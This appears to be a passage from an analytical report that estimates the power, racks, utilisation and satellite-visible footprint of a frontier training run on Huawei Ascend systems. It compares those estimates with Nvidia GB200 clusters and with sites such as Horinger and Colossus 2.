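The racks would cover about 4,200 square metres if packed as densely as in the Institute for Progress layout, compared with 440 for the GB200 baseline. The average CloudMatrix rack draws 35 kW, about a quarter as much as a GB200 rack. The cluster therefore produces 2.3 times as much heat as the baseline but spreads it over nearly ten times the floor area.

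With the same peak factor of 1.4 as the baseline, the Ascend site needs about 86 MW of facility power, compared with the baseline's 37 MW. Huawei Cloud's liquid-cooled AI data centers in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Anhui have reduced the ratio of facility power to IT power to 1.1, according to a company release, AAP's *Huawei Cloud*. At that ratio, the cluster would need about 68 MW, or 1.8 times the baseline. This comparison favors Huawei, since 1.1 is a vendor's claim and probably a yearly average, while 1.4 allows for the hottest conditions. Still, efficient cooling in a cold region can offset a noticeable part of the extra power the Ascend chips need.

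If the Ascend chips reached only 25% utilisation instead of 35%, the cluster would need 87 MW and about 2,470 racks. Like the A100, the 910C has no FP8 mode, so its penalty doubles to 4.6 against a GB200 cluster that trains in FP8. The 910C does support INT8, and Zuo and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model kept its accuracy when they ran it in that format. But that result is for inference, and training is far more sensitive to the loss of precision.

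### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD succeeds the hardware behind the CloudMatrix 384. "SuperPoD" is Huawei's name for a group of racks that works as one computer. Xu announced it in 2025 with up to 8,192 chips. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) reports that the version for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was smaller, with 1,024 chips. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), a report on the event for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes 16 compute racks of 64 chips each and gives 8,192 chips as the maximum.

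Huawei has published no power figure for the CloudMatrix, but it lists each compute rack of this system at about 100 kW, with a speed of 31.1 PFLOP/s in 16-bit and 58.8 PFLOP/s in FP8. The chips in this version have less memory than Xu announced (96 GB instead of 144 GB) and run slightly below the 1,000 TFLOP/s he gave for FP8.

At 16 bits, the reference run needs about 1,060 compute racks, which hold 68,000 chips and draw 106 MW at their listed power. That is four times the baseline power and 1.7 times the power needed on the CloudMatrix. In FP8, the run needs 560 compute racks, 36,000 chips and 56 MW. The GB200's requirement also falls, to 13 MW, so the power ratio is still a little over four.

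Huawei's figure does not cover the racks that hold the switches. Xu's full configuration has 128 compute racks and 32 communication racks. At that ratio, the 16-bit cluster needs about 270 communication racks. If each draws half as much power as a compute rack, they add 13 MW and bring the total to 120 MW. A communication rack probably draws less than that, so 120 MW is a reasonable upper bound.

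The true power could also be well below the listing, because "about 100 kW" may describe what the rack's power supply and cooling can support. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Huawei's Atlas 350, a plug-in card with a 950PR, draws 600 watts. The 950DT uses the same dies and faster memory, so it is unlikely to draw less. Multiplying this by Epoch AI's overhead factors for Nvidia systems, 1.53 inside the server and 1.14 outside it, gives a lower bound of about 1,050 watts per chip, or 71 MW for the cluster.

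| Reference run | Chips | Racks | IT power | Power relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, BF16 | 13,200 | 184 | 27 MW | 1.0 |
| CloudMatrix 384, BF16 | 42,300 | 1,760 | 62 MW | 2.3 |
| Atlas 950, BF16 | 68,000 | 1,330 | 71–120 MW | 2.7–4.5 |
| GB200 NVL72, FP8 | 6,600 | 92 | 13 MW | 1.0 |
| Atlas 950, FP8 | 36,000 | 700 | 38–63 MW | 2.8–4.7 |

The upper half of the 16-bit range looks more likely, because another Huawei product also has a high power rating per chip. Huawei gives a maximum input of 14.5 kW for the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs. That is 1.8 kW per chip, compared with 1.6 kW for the SuperPoD. But both figures are ratings, not measurements, and the A100 server that ServeTheHome tested drew 20% less than Nvidia's rating for its own version. If the Atlas 950's compute racks fell short of their rating by a similar amount, they would draw about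 85 MW, or a little over three times the baseline.

Even at the lower bound, the Atlas 950 needs slightly more power than the CloudMatrix for the same 16-bit arithmetic, which is odd for a newer chip. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the CloudMatrix figure is an outside estimate of the system's power while the Atlas figure is a manufacturer's rating. In FP8, the Atlas needs about the same power or less, so a developer gains from the new system mainly by switching to FP8.

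The new Atlas racks are much denser than the CloudMatrix's. Huawei's older *Atlas 900 PoD* held 64 of the original Ascend chips in a rack of the same height and width and drew at most 43 kW. The new rack holds the same number of chips but draws more than twice as much power. It would exceed the 80 kW per rack that Huawei Cloud advertised for its liquid-cooled data centers in 2025, so an operator might have to upgrade the cooling or leave gaps between racks.

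Xu gives a floor area of 1,000 square metres for the full system of 160 racks. The reference run at 16 bits would need 8.3 such systems, or about 8,300 square metres. This is nearly 20 times the 440 square metres for the GB200 baseline, but the two figures assume very different layouts. Huawei allows more than six square metres per rack, although each rack covers only 0.84. At the density used for the Nvidia clusters, the same racks would fit into about 3,200 square metres, less than the CloudMatrix cluster needs. Neither figure includes the power equipment, chillers, batteries and offices that a real campus also needs, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* points out.

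Optical links let the operator place racks farther apart. Xu puts their range at over 200 metres, four times the limit on the main network cables in Nvidia's H100 design. The operator could therefore spread an Atlas cluster across a large hall, or possibly across neighbouring buildings, without changing the network.

Nvidia's lead in density is much larger at lower precision. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares 16 exaFLOP/s (16 × 10^18 FLOP/s) in FP4 from Huawei's 160 racks with 18 exaFLOP/s from five racks of Nvidia's Rubin generation, a 36-fold difference per rack. At 16 bits, where the reference run needs 115 Rubin racks, the difference is about 12-fold. The 12-fold figure is the better guide to current training clusters because few developers train in FP4 so far.

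An operator without liquid cooling can still use the 950, but the reference run would take about 9,700 air-cooled Atlas 650E servers. Their combined maximum input is 141 MW, over five times the baseline even before counting network equipment. Huawei markets the server for inference, and given these figures, few developers would probably choose it for a large training run. However, air-cooled servers can go into existing data centers, so the operator may not need a new building.

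### Other Chinese chips

Several other Chinese companies make AI chips, including Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren. Comparable power data for their systems are scarce, and chip counts are a poor substitute. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Dawning 8000, from the computer maker Sugon, as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards. If each card drew 600 watts, like Huawei's Atlas 350, the cards alone would need 60 MW. But without the cards' rated speed, we can't estimate how long the cluster would take to finish the reference run.

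If SMIC makes these chips, their power penalty is unlikely to be much smaller than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin. A company could design a more efficient chip than the Ascend on the same process, but it would still be limited by SMIC's lower transistor density.

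## How much of their rated speed do Chinese chips deliver in training?

The power ratios for Huawei's systems are based on the assumption that Ascend chips reach 35% utilisation, the same as the GB200s. Published training runs suggest that they can, as Huawei reports 30% for one large model and 52% for another. But those runs were tuned by engineers who knew the chips well, and the largest used 8,192 processors, about a tenth of what the reference run needs. Less practised operators would probably get closer to 25%, which would raise the power ratio from 2.3 to 3.2.

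### Why the chips spend time waiting

Programs run on Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN includes a library of ready-made operations, a compiler and a library for communication between chips, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains. An adapter translates commands from PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, into CANN operations. If CANN handles an operation badly, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. Huawei released CANN more than a decade after Nvidia released CUDA, and Blablová and Rahman write that developers often find it buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help move their training code to CANN.

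A chip's firmware can also slow training. When China Telecom trained its TeleChat3 models on Ascend chips, the firmware treated a series of very short operations as idle time and lowered the clock speed to save power. Changing the firmware raised training speed by 25–30% on 4,096 devices, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Many of the paper's authors work at Huawei, and a customer without Huawei's help might never have found the cause.

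Using more chips also lowers utilisation. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers often divide its layers among groups of chips that work like the stations of an assembly line. Some groups are idle at the start and end of each training step. With p groups and each step's data split into m portions, the idle share of chip time is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model with eight stations and 16 portions, so without further changes the chips would have been idle 30% of the time. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei cut this to 6.8% by splitting each station's layers into six smaller groups and interleaving them. If Huawei had doubled the number of chips without increasing the data per step, each assembly line would have received only eight portions, and the chips would have been idle 47% of the time, or about 13% with interleaving. Developers can't freely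 increase the data per step to compensate, because beyond a certain point the model learns less from the extra data.

Data also moves more slowly between Ascend chips than between Nvidia's. The Pangu Ultra cluster had fast links among the eight processors in each server, but each processor had only 25 gigabytes (200 gigabits) per second between servers. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second within a 72-GPU rack and 100 outside it. Huawei's CloudMatrix narrows the gap, with 400 gigabytes per second for each chip. The much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD can't carry full-speed traffic between all its chips at once, so its performance depends more on how well the software keeps communication between nearby chips.

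Finally, a larger cluster has more parts that can fail, and one failure can stop the whole run. Suppose each chip, with its share of the network, causes one interruption every five years. A cluster of 13,200 Nvidia GPUs would then stop every 3.3 hours, and the 42,300 Ascend chips of the reference run would stop about once an hour. If each interruption wasted ten minutes, the Nvidia cluster would lose 5% of its time and the Ascend cluster 16%. These failure rates are only illustrative, but the real difference could be larger because the Ascend system uses many more optical parts.

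### The utilisation that developers report

Three technical reports from 2025 give utilisation for large training runs on Ascend. All three runs used 910B processors, each roughly half a 910C.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Processors | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 | 43%, later 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 718 billion, 39 billion active | about 6,000 | 30% |
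| TeleChat2 | China Telecom | 115 billion | 512–6,144 | 34–36% |

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the reference run. Huawei emphasises that the training loss, which measures the model's errors, never spiked. This is evidence that learning was stable, which Huawei attributes to the model's design, but it is little indication of how often the hardware failed.

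Utilisation is lower for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised subnetworks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The chips must send each token to the right experts, and the other chips have to wait for those with the most popular experts. Huawei started at 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 processors and later reached 30%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) attributes the improvement to better memory management, communication that overlaps with computation, less waiting for the servers' ordinary processors, and fused operations that move less data. Depending on the software, training the same model on the same type of chip can therefore take over one and a half times as much power.

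The TeleChat2 result is probably the best guide to what a capable customer can achieve. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports utilisation of 36.3% on 512 processors and 34.1% on 6,144, although the team had to interleave the work more finely to keep the drop that small. China Telecom had trained the previous version of TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s, so it did not start out as an Ascend specialist.

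### Why these percentages are hard to compare

Developers measure both useful work and rated speed in different ways.

Huawei's 30% utilisation figure for the Pangu Ultra MoE run can be checked against the run's throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second. With 39 billion active parameters and six operations per parameter for each token, that is 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 56 TFLOP/s per processor. Utilisation would be 15% if the 910B is rated at 376 TFLOP/s, as Blablová and Rahman list it, or 19% at the 295 TFLOP/s listed in *Ascend to Science* (2026). Huawei's figure presumably also counts attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, which the six-operation rule leaves out.

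The 910C's measured efficiency also depends on which rated speed is used. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Huawei's systems, uses a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per chip, which appears to refer to one of the 910C's two dies. The CloudMatrix calculation uses 780 TFLOP/s for both dies, or 390 each. The same run therefore looks about 10% more efficient when measured against the paper's lower peak.

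Nvidia's chips also have low utilisation under a strict count. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the six-operation rule and reports 21% utilisation in steady training on Nvidia B300s. Slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18%. On this count, Nvidia's utilisation in steady training is only 1.1 to 1.4 times that of Pangu Ultra MoE. The comparison is rough because the models and clusters differ, but it suggests that 35% may be optimistic for both manufacturers' chips. A similar shortfall for both would leave the power ratio unchanged.

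A test of the chip itself gives a similar result. DeepSeek found that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply this percentage to the H100's rated speed and conclude that the 910C achieved about 80% of its own rating. But they also cite tests in which the H100 reached only 700–750 TFLOP/s in matrix multiplication. If DeepSeek compared achieved speeds, the 910C reached 420–450 TFLOP/s, or 56–60% of its rating, compared with 71–76% for the H100. The H100's percentage would then be about 1.3 times the 910C's, before any losses in the network.

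### Models trained on Chinese chips in 2026

As of June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). Pre-training is the first and most computationally demanding stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

The best-documented case since then is China Telecom's Xing 4. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the developers pre-trained a version with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. They made training about 10% faster by using 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, because the 910C is good at large matrix multiplications but relatively weak at the smaller steps between them. Keeping background tasks away from the servers' training processes added another 1–2% on 512 cards but 5–10% on 8,192, so small delays evidently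 slow training more as a cluster grows.

The paper mostly reports relative gains, but its step times allow a rough estimate of utilisation. In tests on 1,024 processors, the developers cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds. Each step covered 4.2 million tokens, so by the six-operation rule each processor did about 17 TFLOP/s of useful work. That is less than 5% of the rated speed of even half a 910C. However, the tests used sequences of 262,144 tokens, and attention took nearly two thirds of the computing time measured in one layer's forward pass. The six-operation rule doesn't count attention, so the estimate is far too low for ordinary pre-training on shorter sequences.

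iFlytek's Spark-X2.6, released in October 2026, is about the same size, with 293 billion parameters. The company credits "fully domestic computing infrastructure", in the words of People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026), which also mentions a domestic cluster of 10,000 cards for inference. This is weaker evidence about training than the Xing 4 paper, but iFlytek does have a record here. Its Spark 3.5 was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, in January 2024.

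Developers also have a strong reason to accept poor utilisation if the alternative is too few chips. In December 2026, the founder of the AI company MiniMax gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

The main counterexample to Huawei's successes is DeepSeek's attempt in 2025 to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Financial Times reported the failure in August 2025, citing unnamed sources. Weeks earlier, Blablová and Rahman had mentioned unconfirmed social media rumours that DeepSeek had trained R2 on Ascend 910Bs.

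The model's size and type don't seem enough to explain the failure. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which is slightly larger than R1 and has a similar design, on Ascend in the same year. Pangu Ultra also went through reinforcement learning, the stage that gives reasoning models much of their ability. DeepSeek may have attempted a larger run, but Epoch AI's account doesn't include a chip count.

The cases more likely differ in how far each developer could adapt its model to the chip than in help from Huawei's engineers, who assisted both DeepSeek and China Telecom. Huawei used a simulator to choose Pangu Ultra MoE's design from about 10,000 configurations, and China Telecom refined its models and software over several generations on Ascend. DeepSeek had built its earlier models and training code for Nvidia hardware, so it would have had to move that code to CANN while trying to release a competitive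 model. It could return to Nvidia when this took too long.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team updated all the model's parameters, which is a demanding test of the software. But post-training needs much less computation than pre-training, and the cluster was about a fortieth of the size the reference run requires. Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training despite their success in inference.

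In December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend. The company said its own operations had shown that Ascend could meet the highest standards for inference, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). The endorsement is notable because DeepSeek had given up on training with the same chips, but it doesn't show that the company could now pre-train a frontier model on them.

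### The combined penalty

A fall in utilisation from 35% to 25% multiplies the number of chips by 1.4, and the power too if each chip draws the same amount as before. Combining this with the hardware penalty gives three cases, all for 16-bit training and relative to GB200s at 35% utilisation:

| Case | System and utilisation | Chips | Racks | IT power | Power relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
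| Low | CloudMatrix at 35% | 42,300 | 1,760 | 62 MW | 2.3 |
| Middle | CloudMatrix at 25% | 59,200 | 2,470 | 87 MW | 3.2 |
| High | Atlas 950 at 25%, upper power estimate | 95,000 | 1,860 | 168 MW | 6.3 |

In the low case, I assume that Ascend loses no more of its rated speed than Nvidia does, which the TeleChat2 result makes plausible for an experienced team. Training a dense model like Pangu Ultra could raise Ascend's utilisation above 35%, but it would probably raise Nvidia's too, so I don't expect a penalty much below 2.3.

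The middle case uses the upper end of the 1.1–1.4 range from the comparison with Beam, because Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer does and the reference cluster would be several times larger than any documented one. A badly tuned CloudMatrix cluster could do worse. At 18.9% of its rated speed, where Pangu Ultra MoE started, it would need about 115 MW, or 4.3 times the baseline.

The high case depends more on the Atlas 950's uncertain power draw than on its utilisation. With the lower power estimate, the same cluster would need 99 MW, or 3.7 times the baseline. All the cases with reduced utilisation may somewhat overstate power use, because chips draw less power while they wait for data. This doesn't affect the number of chips and racks.

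If the GB200s train in FP8 at 35% utilisation, the power needed in the middle case rises to about 6.4 times that of the GB200s, because the CloudMatrix would still have to train at 16 bits. An operator who can't get the extra chips or electricity could keep the 62 MW cluster and train for 140 days instead of 100.

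## What does a large Ascend data center look like from above?

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images. Colossus 2, which runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, uses 0.85 kW. The Ascend site therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same rated speed, close to the 2.3 calculated from the CloudMatrix 384's specifications. But the two results aren't independent, because the images show only how much heat the buildings can remove, and Epoch AI had to assume a power draw per chip to estimate the number of chips. The images are therefore little evidence of how efficient the chips are.

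### Estimating power from cooling equipment

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones (West, South and North) of nearly identical three-storey buildings, on land cleared of villages. The campus probably serves many kinds of customer, but Huawei's documents mention "hypernode" servers, which are mainly meant for training and running large models. Four buildings in the West and South zones have dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye estimate these four could support 286 MW of IT power.

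Satellites can't see chips, so the estimate relies on cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site must release outdoors. From above, a cooling tower looks like a box with one or more large round fans on top. Most such features are recognisable in images with 50-centimetre pixels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but recognising the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers usually requires pixels below 30 centimetres.

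Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from fans to megawatts. Its researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove.

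A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test of the model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute carry away about 4.4 kW of heat, so that flow implies a capacity of 212 MW.

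The model's estimate was also nearly exact in the other case where Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had only a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these reference cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications suggest that cooling capacity estimates could be off by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

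Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

Even if an estimate of cooling capacity is correct, the computers may use much less power than the cooling could support. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives each building there 79 MW of IT power, far below the 210 MW of heat that the seven towers could remove. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling. If Huawei did the same at Horinger, the 286 MW estimate is too high.

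### Which buildings are running?

Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity in images taken at different times. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Epoch AI also noted cars parked in front of one building.

| Building | Zone | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
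|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 | 2.2 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 | 2.0 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 | 2.1 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (projected) | 46 MW | 23,000 | 2.0 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 | 3.6 |

These dates are approximate. For each operating building, the date is that of the first image in which Epoch AI judged it to be running. For Building 2, Epoch AI took the date of the completion filing from a local government announcement (around September 23, 2026) and added three months for installing the servers.

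Epoch AI puts the first four buildings in the table at a total of 216 MW rather than 286 MW because it assumes only about 76% of the racks are in use. That percentage is the reported occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, which has other data centers, so it may not be right for Huawei's buildings. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW.

Cottier and Bye report 81,000 H100-equivalents, so the power per H100-equivalent is 170 MW ÷ 81,000, or 2.1 kW. Dividing the 286 MW by 81,000 gives 3.5 kW, which is too high because the 286 MW is the full capacity of four buildings, while the chips are in three partly filled ones.

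### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site where the chip type is unknown by dividing the site's IT power by the power that the most likely chip needs, including its share of the server and network. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales to decide which Ascend chips were available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. They concluded that the first building holds a mix of 910Cs and 910Bs and the others hold only 910Cs. They estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are running across the site.

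This split has little effect on the result, because the two chips provide about the same computing capacity per watt. The result depends more on the chips being Ascends, but Huawei is very unlikely to fill its flagship campus with anything else.

Cottier and Bye then count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and get 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The cooling model's usual error explains only part of that interval's width. If 80% of the model's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, about 90% should fall within a factor of 1.54, assuming overestimates and underestimates are equally common. That error alone would give a range of 53,000 to 125,000.

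The other steps must therefore add a lot of uncertainty, especially downward. The occupancy rate is one likely source. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise by about a third, to 107,000, but if the buildings were mostly empty, it could fall by much more. Some of the racks might also hold ordinary cloud servers. The power per chip is uncertain too. If each 910C, including its share of the other equipment, drew 1,200 watts instead of about 1,500, the same 170 MW would support roughly 101,000 H100-equivalents.

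An observer who didn't know whose site it was would have a far wider range of estimates for its computing power. Based on the earlier server figures, plus 10% for the network, 170 MW could power the equivalent of about 213,000 H100s if the site used GB200s, 121,000 if it used H100s, or only 24,000–32,000 if it used H20s.

### Comparison with Memphis and Omaha

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | kW per H100-equivalent |
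|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.10 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 1.80 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPUs | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity and uses 5.6 times the power. A more recent version of Epoch AI's database raises the figures for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW. That would give it 18 times Horinger's capacity, without changing Colossus 2's power per H100-equivalent.

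The Colossus 2 figures are much better documented. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceX's stock market filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first cluster, or 1.9 kW per processor. For the second cluster, it lists 110,000 GB300s on 220 MW, followed by at least 220,000 more on over 400 MW. Epoch AI treats these figures as server power and adds 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 946 MW. It separately estimates about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines. If the filing is accurate, the cooling model's estimate was about 10% too low.

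A building's size can reveal little about its chips. Google Omaha's three buildings have 79 MW each, but Epoch AI estimates that the first holds 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000. Epoch assumes that Google filled each building with the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) available when the building opened. The first building, which opened in 2024, works out at 2.0 kW per H100-equivalent, about the same as Horinger, so a site that looks inefficient may just be a few years old.

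### Does Horinger confirm the calculation?

The reference run would need about 41% of Horinger's capacity, or 70 MW, for 100 days. The calculation from the CloudMatrix's specifications gave 62 MW. Part of the difference comes from Cottier and Bye rating the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 instead of 0.79.

This close agreement was almost guaranteed. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives 1,500 watts per chip, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of 1,456 watts for the CloudMatrix. But Epoch AI normally calculates the number of chips from an assumed power per chip, so dividing the site's power by the number of chips largely recovers that assumption, which may itself come from the SemiAnalysis estimate. If the cooling model were wrong by a factor of two, the estimates of power and chip count would both change by that factor, and Horinger would still come out at 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

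Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI infers that this site also holds 910Cs. Its power per H100-equivalent is 14% lower than Horinger's, probably because of different assumptions about the same chip. Compared with Colossus 2, the power penalty is 2.1 at Ulanqab and 2.5 at Horinger.

The sales records are a partly independent check. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had used 11% of the total stock by August. That share is plausible for a flagship campus, but 5% or 25% would be too, so the check can rule out gross errors in the number of chips but can't distinguish a power penalty of 2 from one of 3.

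The gap in total capacity is much more certain than the gap in efficiency. Even if the three operating buildings were full, using 225 MW, and each 910C needed only 740 watts (the low estimate for the chip alone, without server or network equipment), the buildings would hold about 304,000 chips. That is equivalent to 231,000 H100s, or about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Building 6 could eventually provide a better test, because a report gives its capacity as 100,000 accelerator cards. Huawei plans to use the Ascend 950 there. Epoch AI assumes 76% occupancy and projects 135 MW, or about 1.8 kW per chip, which matches the upper estimate for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. This figure is still an assumption because the building is under construction. Once the cooling equipment is in place, analysts can use satellite images to estimate the building's power without relying on the number of chips.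 A full building should need about 105 MW at the lower power estimate for the 950 and 176 MW at the upper one. The cooling model could probably distinguish between these, unless Huawei installs a lot of spare cooling.

### Could the North zone contain AI chips?

Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers. In an image from August 2026, one North building has three towers and several small air-cooled chillers on its roof, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed for at least six months. Modern AI servers tend to be over ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips.

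This reasoning works for dense racks of new chips but may not work for older ones. A rack of four A100 servers draws about 26 kW, and an operator could put only one or two servers in each rack. Liquid cooling is typical above 50 kW per rack, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), so these racks could run in a fairly conventional air-cooled hall. An Ascend 910B server might run in one too.

But spreading the chips out doesn't reduce their total heat. For example, a North building with a tenth of the cooling capacity of an average AI building on the campus could support about 7 MW. That is enough for around 7,800 A100s, or 2,500 H100-equivalents, which would add only 3% to the estimate for the site.

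Cooling equipment that isn't visible from above is a bigger problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans but can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Inner Mongolia's cold climate would help a design that draws in outside air through the walls. The North building without visible equipment may therefore be empty, or it may have a cooling system the model doesn't cover. Thermal images could help settle this, since a running building gives off heat whatever its cooling system.

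The omission probably makes the estimate for Horinger somewhat too low, but it's unlikely to change the comparison with Colossus 2. It would matter more to an inspector who used cooling towers to decide which buildings to examine.

### DeepSeek's planned gigawatt site

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. DeepSeek wants to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* gives the location as Ulanqab and the size as roughly one gigawatt, and reports that the site could be partly operating in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

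Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, so 160,000 of them would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. That's almost the same computing power as Horinger has today, but with far more chips.

These chips would need far less than a gigawatt. At the earlier estimate for the Atlas 950 of about 1,050 to 1,760 watts per chip, they would draw 170–280 MW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads could bring this to nearly 400 MW at most. A gigawatt of IT power would support 570,000 to 960,000 chips.

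The two figures are compatible, because the 160,000 chips are only part of the planned capacity. But the gigawatt is a long way off if DeepSeek depends on Huawei. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push* reports that memory shortages could limit production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and that even the 160,000-chip order could take more than a year to fill. At that rate, a gigawatt of 950DTs would take Huawei's entire production for about two years or more.

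Even if DeepSeek used the whole gigawatt for 950DTs, it would have only 280,000–480,000 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the same power would support almost 1.2 million.

The same caution applies to the site described in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. If it were already using a gigawatt, it would have about six times Horinger's power. Yet after a broad search of China's main data center hubs, Cottier and Bye name only VNET's site and Huawei's Wuhu campus as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's computing capacity. They may have missed a very large site, but more likely the gigawatt is what Z.ai eventually plans to reach.

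## Does the extra size make a hidden cluster easier to find?

The extra size makes a hidden cluster somewhat easier to find. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers down to about 10 MW. A site just below that limit can hold about 12,500 H100-equivalents with GB200s, but only 5,400 with Ascend 910Cs. However, an operator with less efficient chips can avoid needing one larger building by training for longer or dividing the run among more sites. Older and Chinese chips can also run in halls that look like ordinary data centers, which offsets part of the effect of their extra size.

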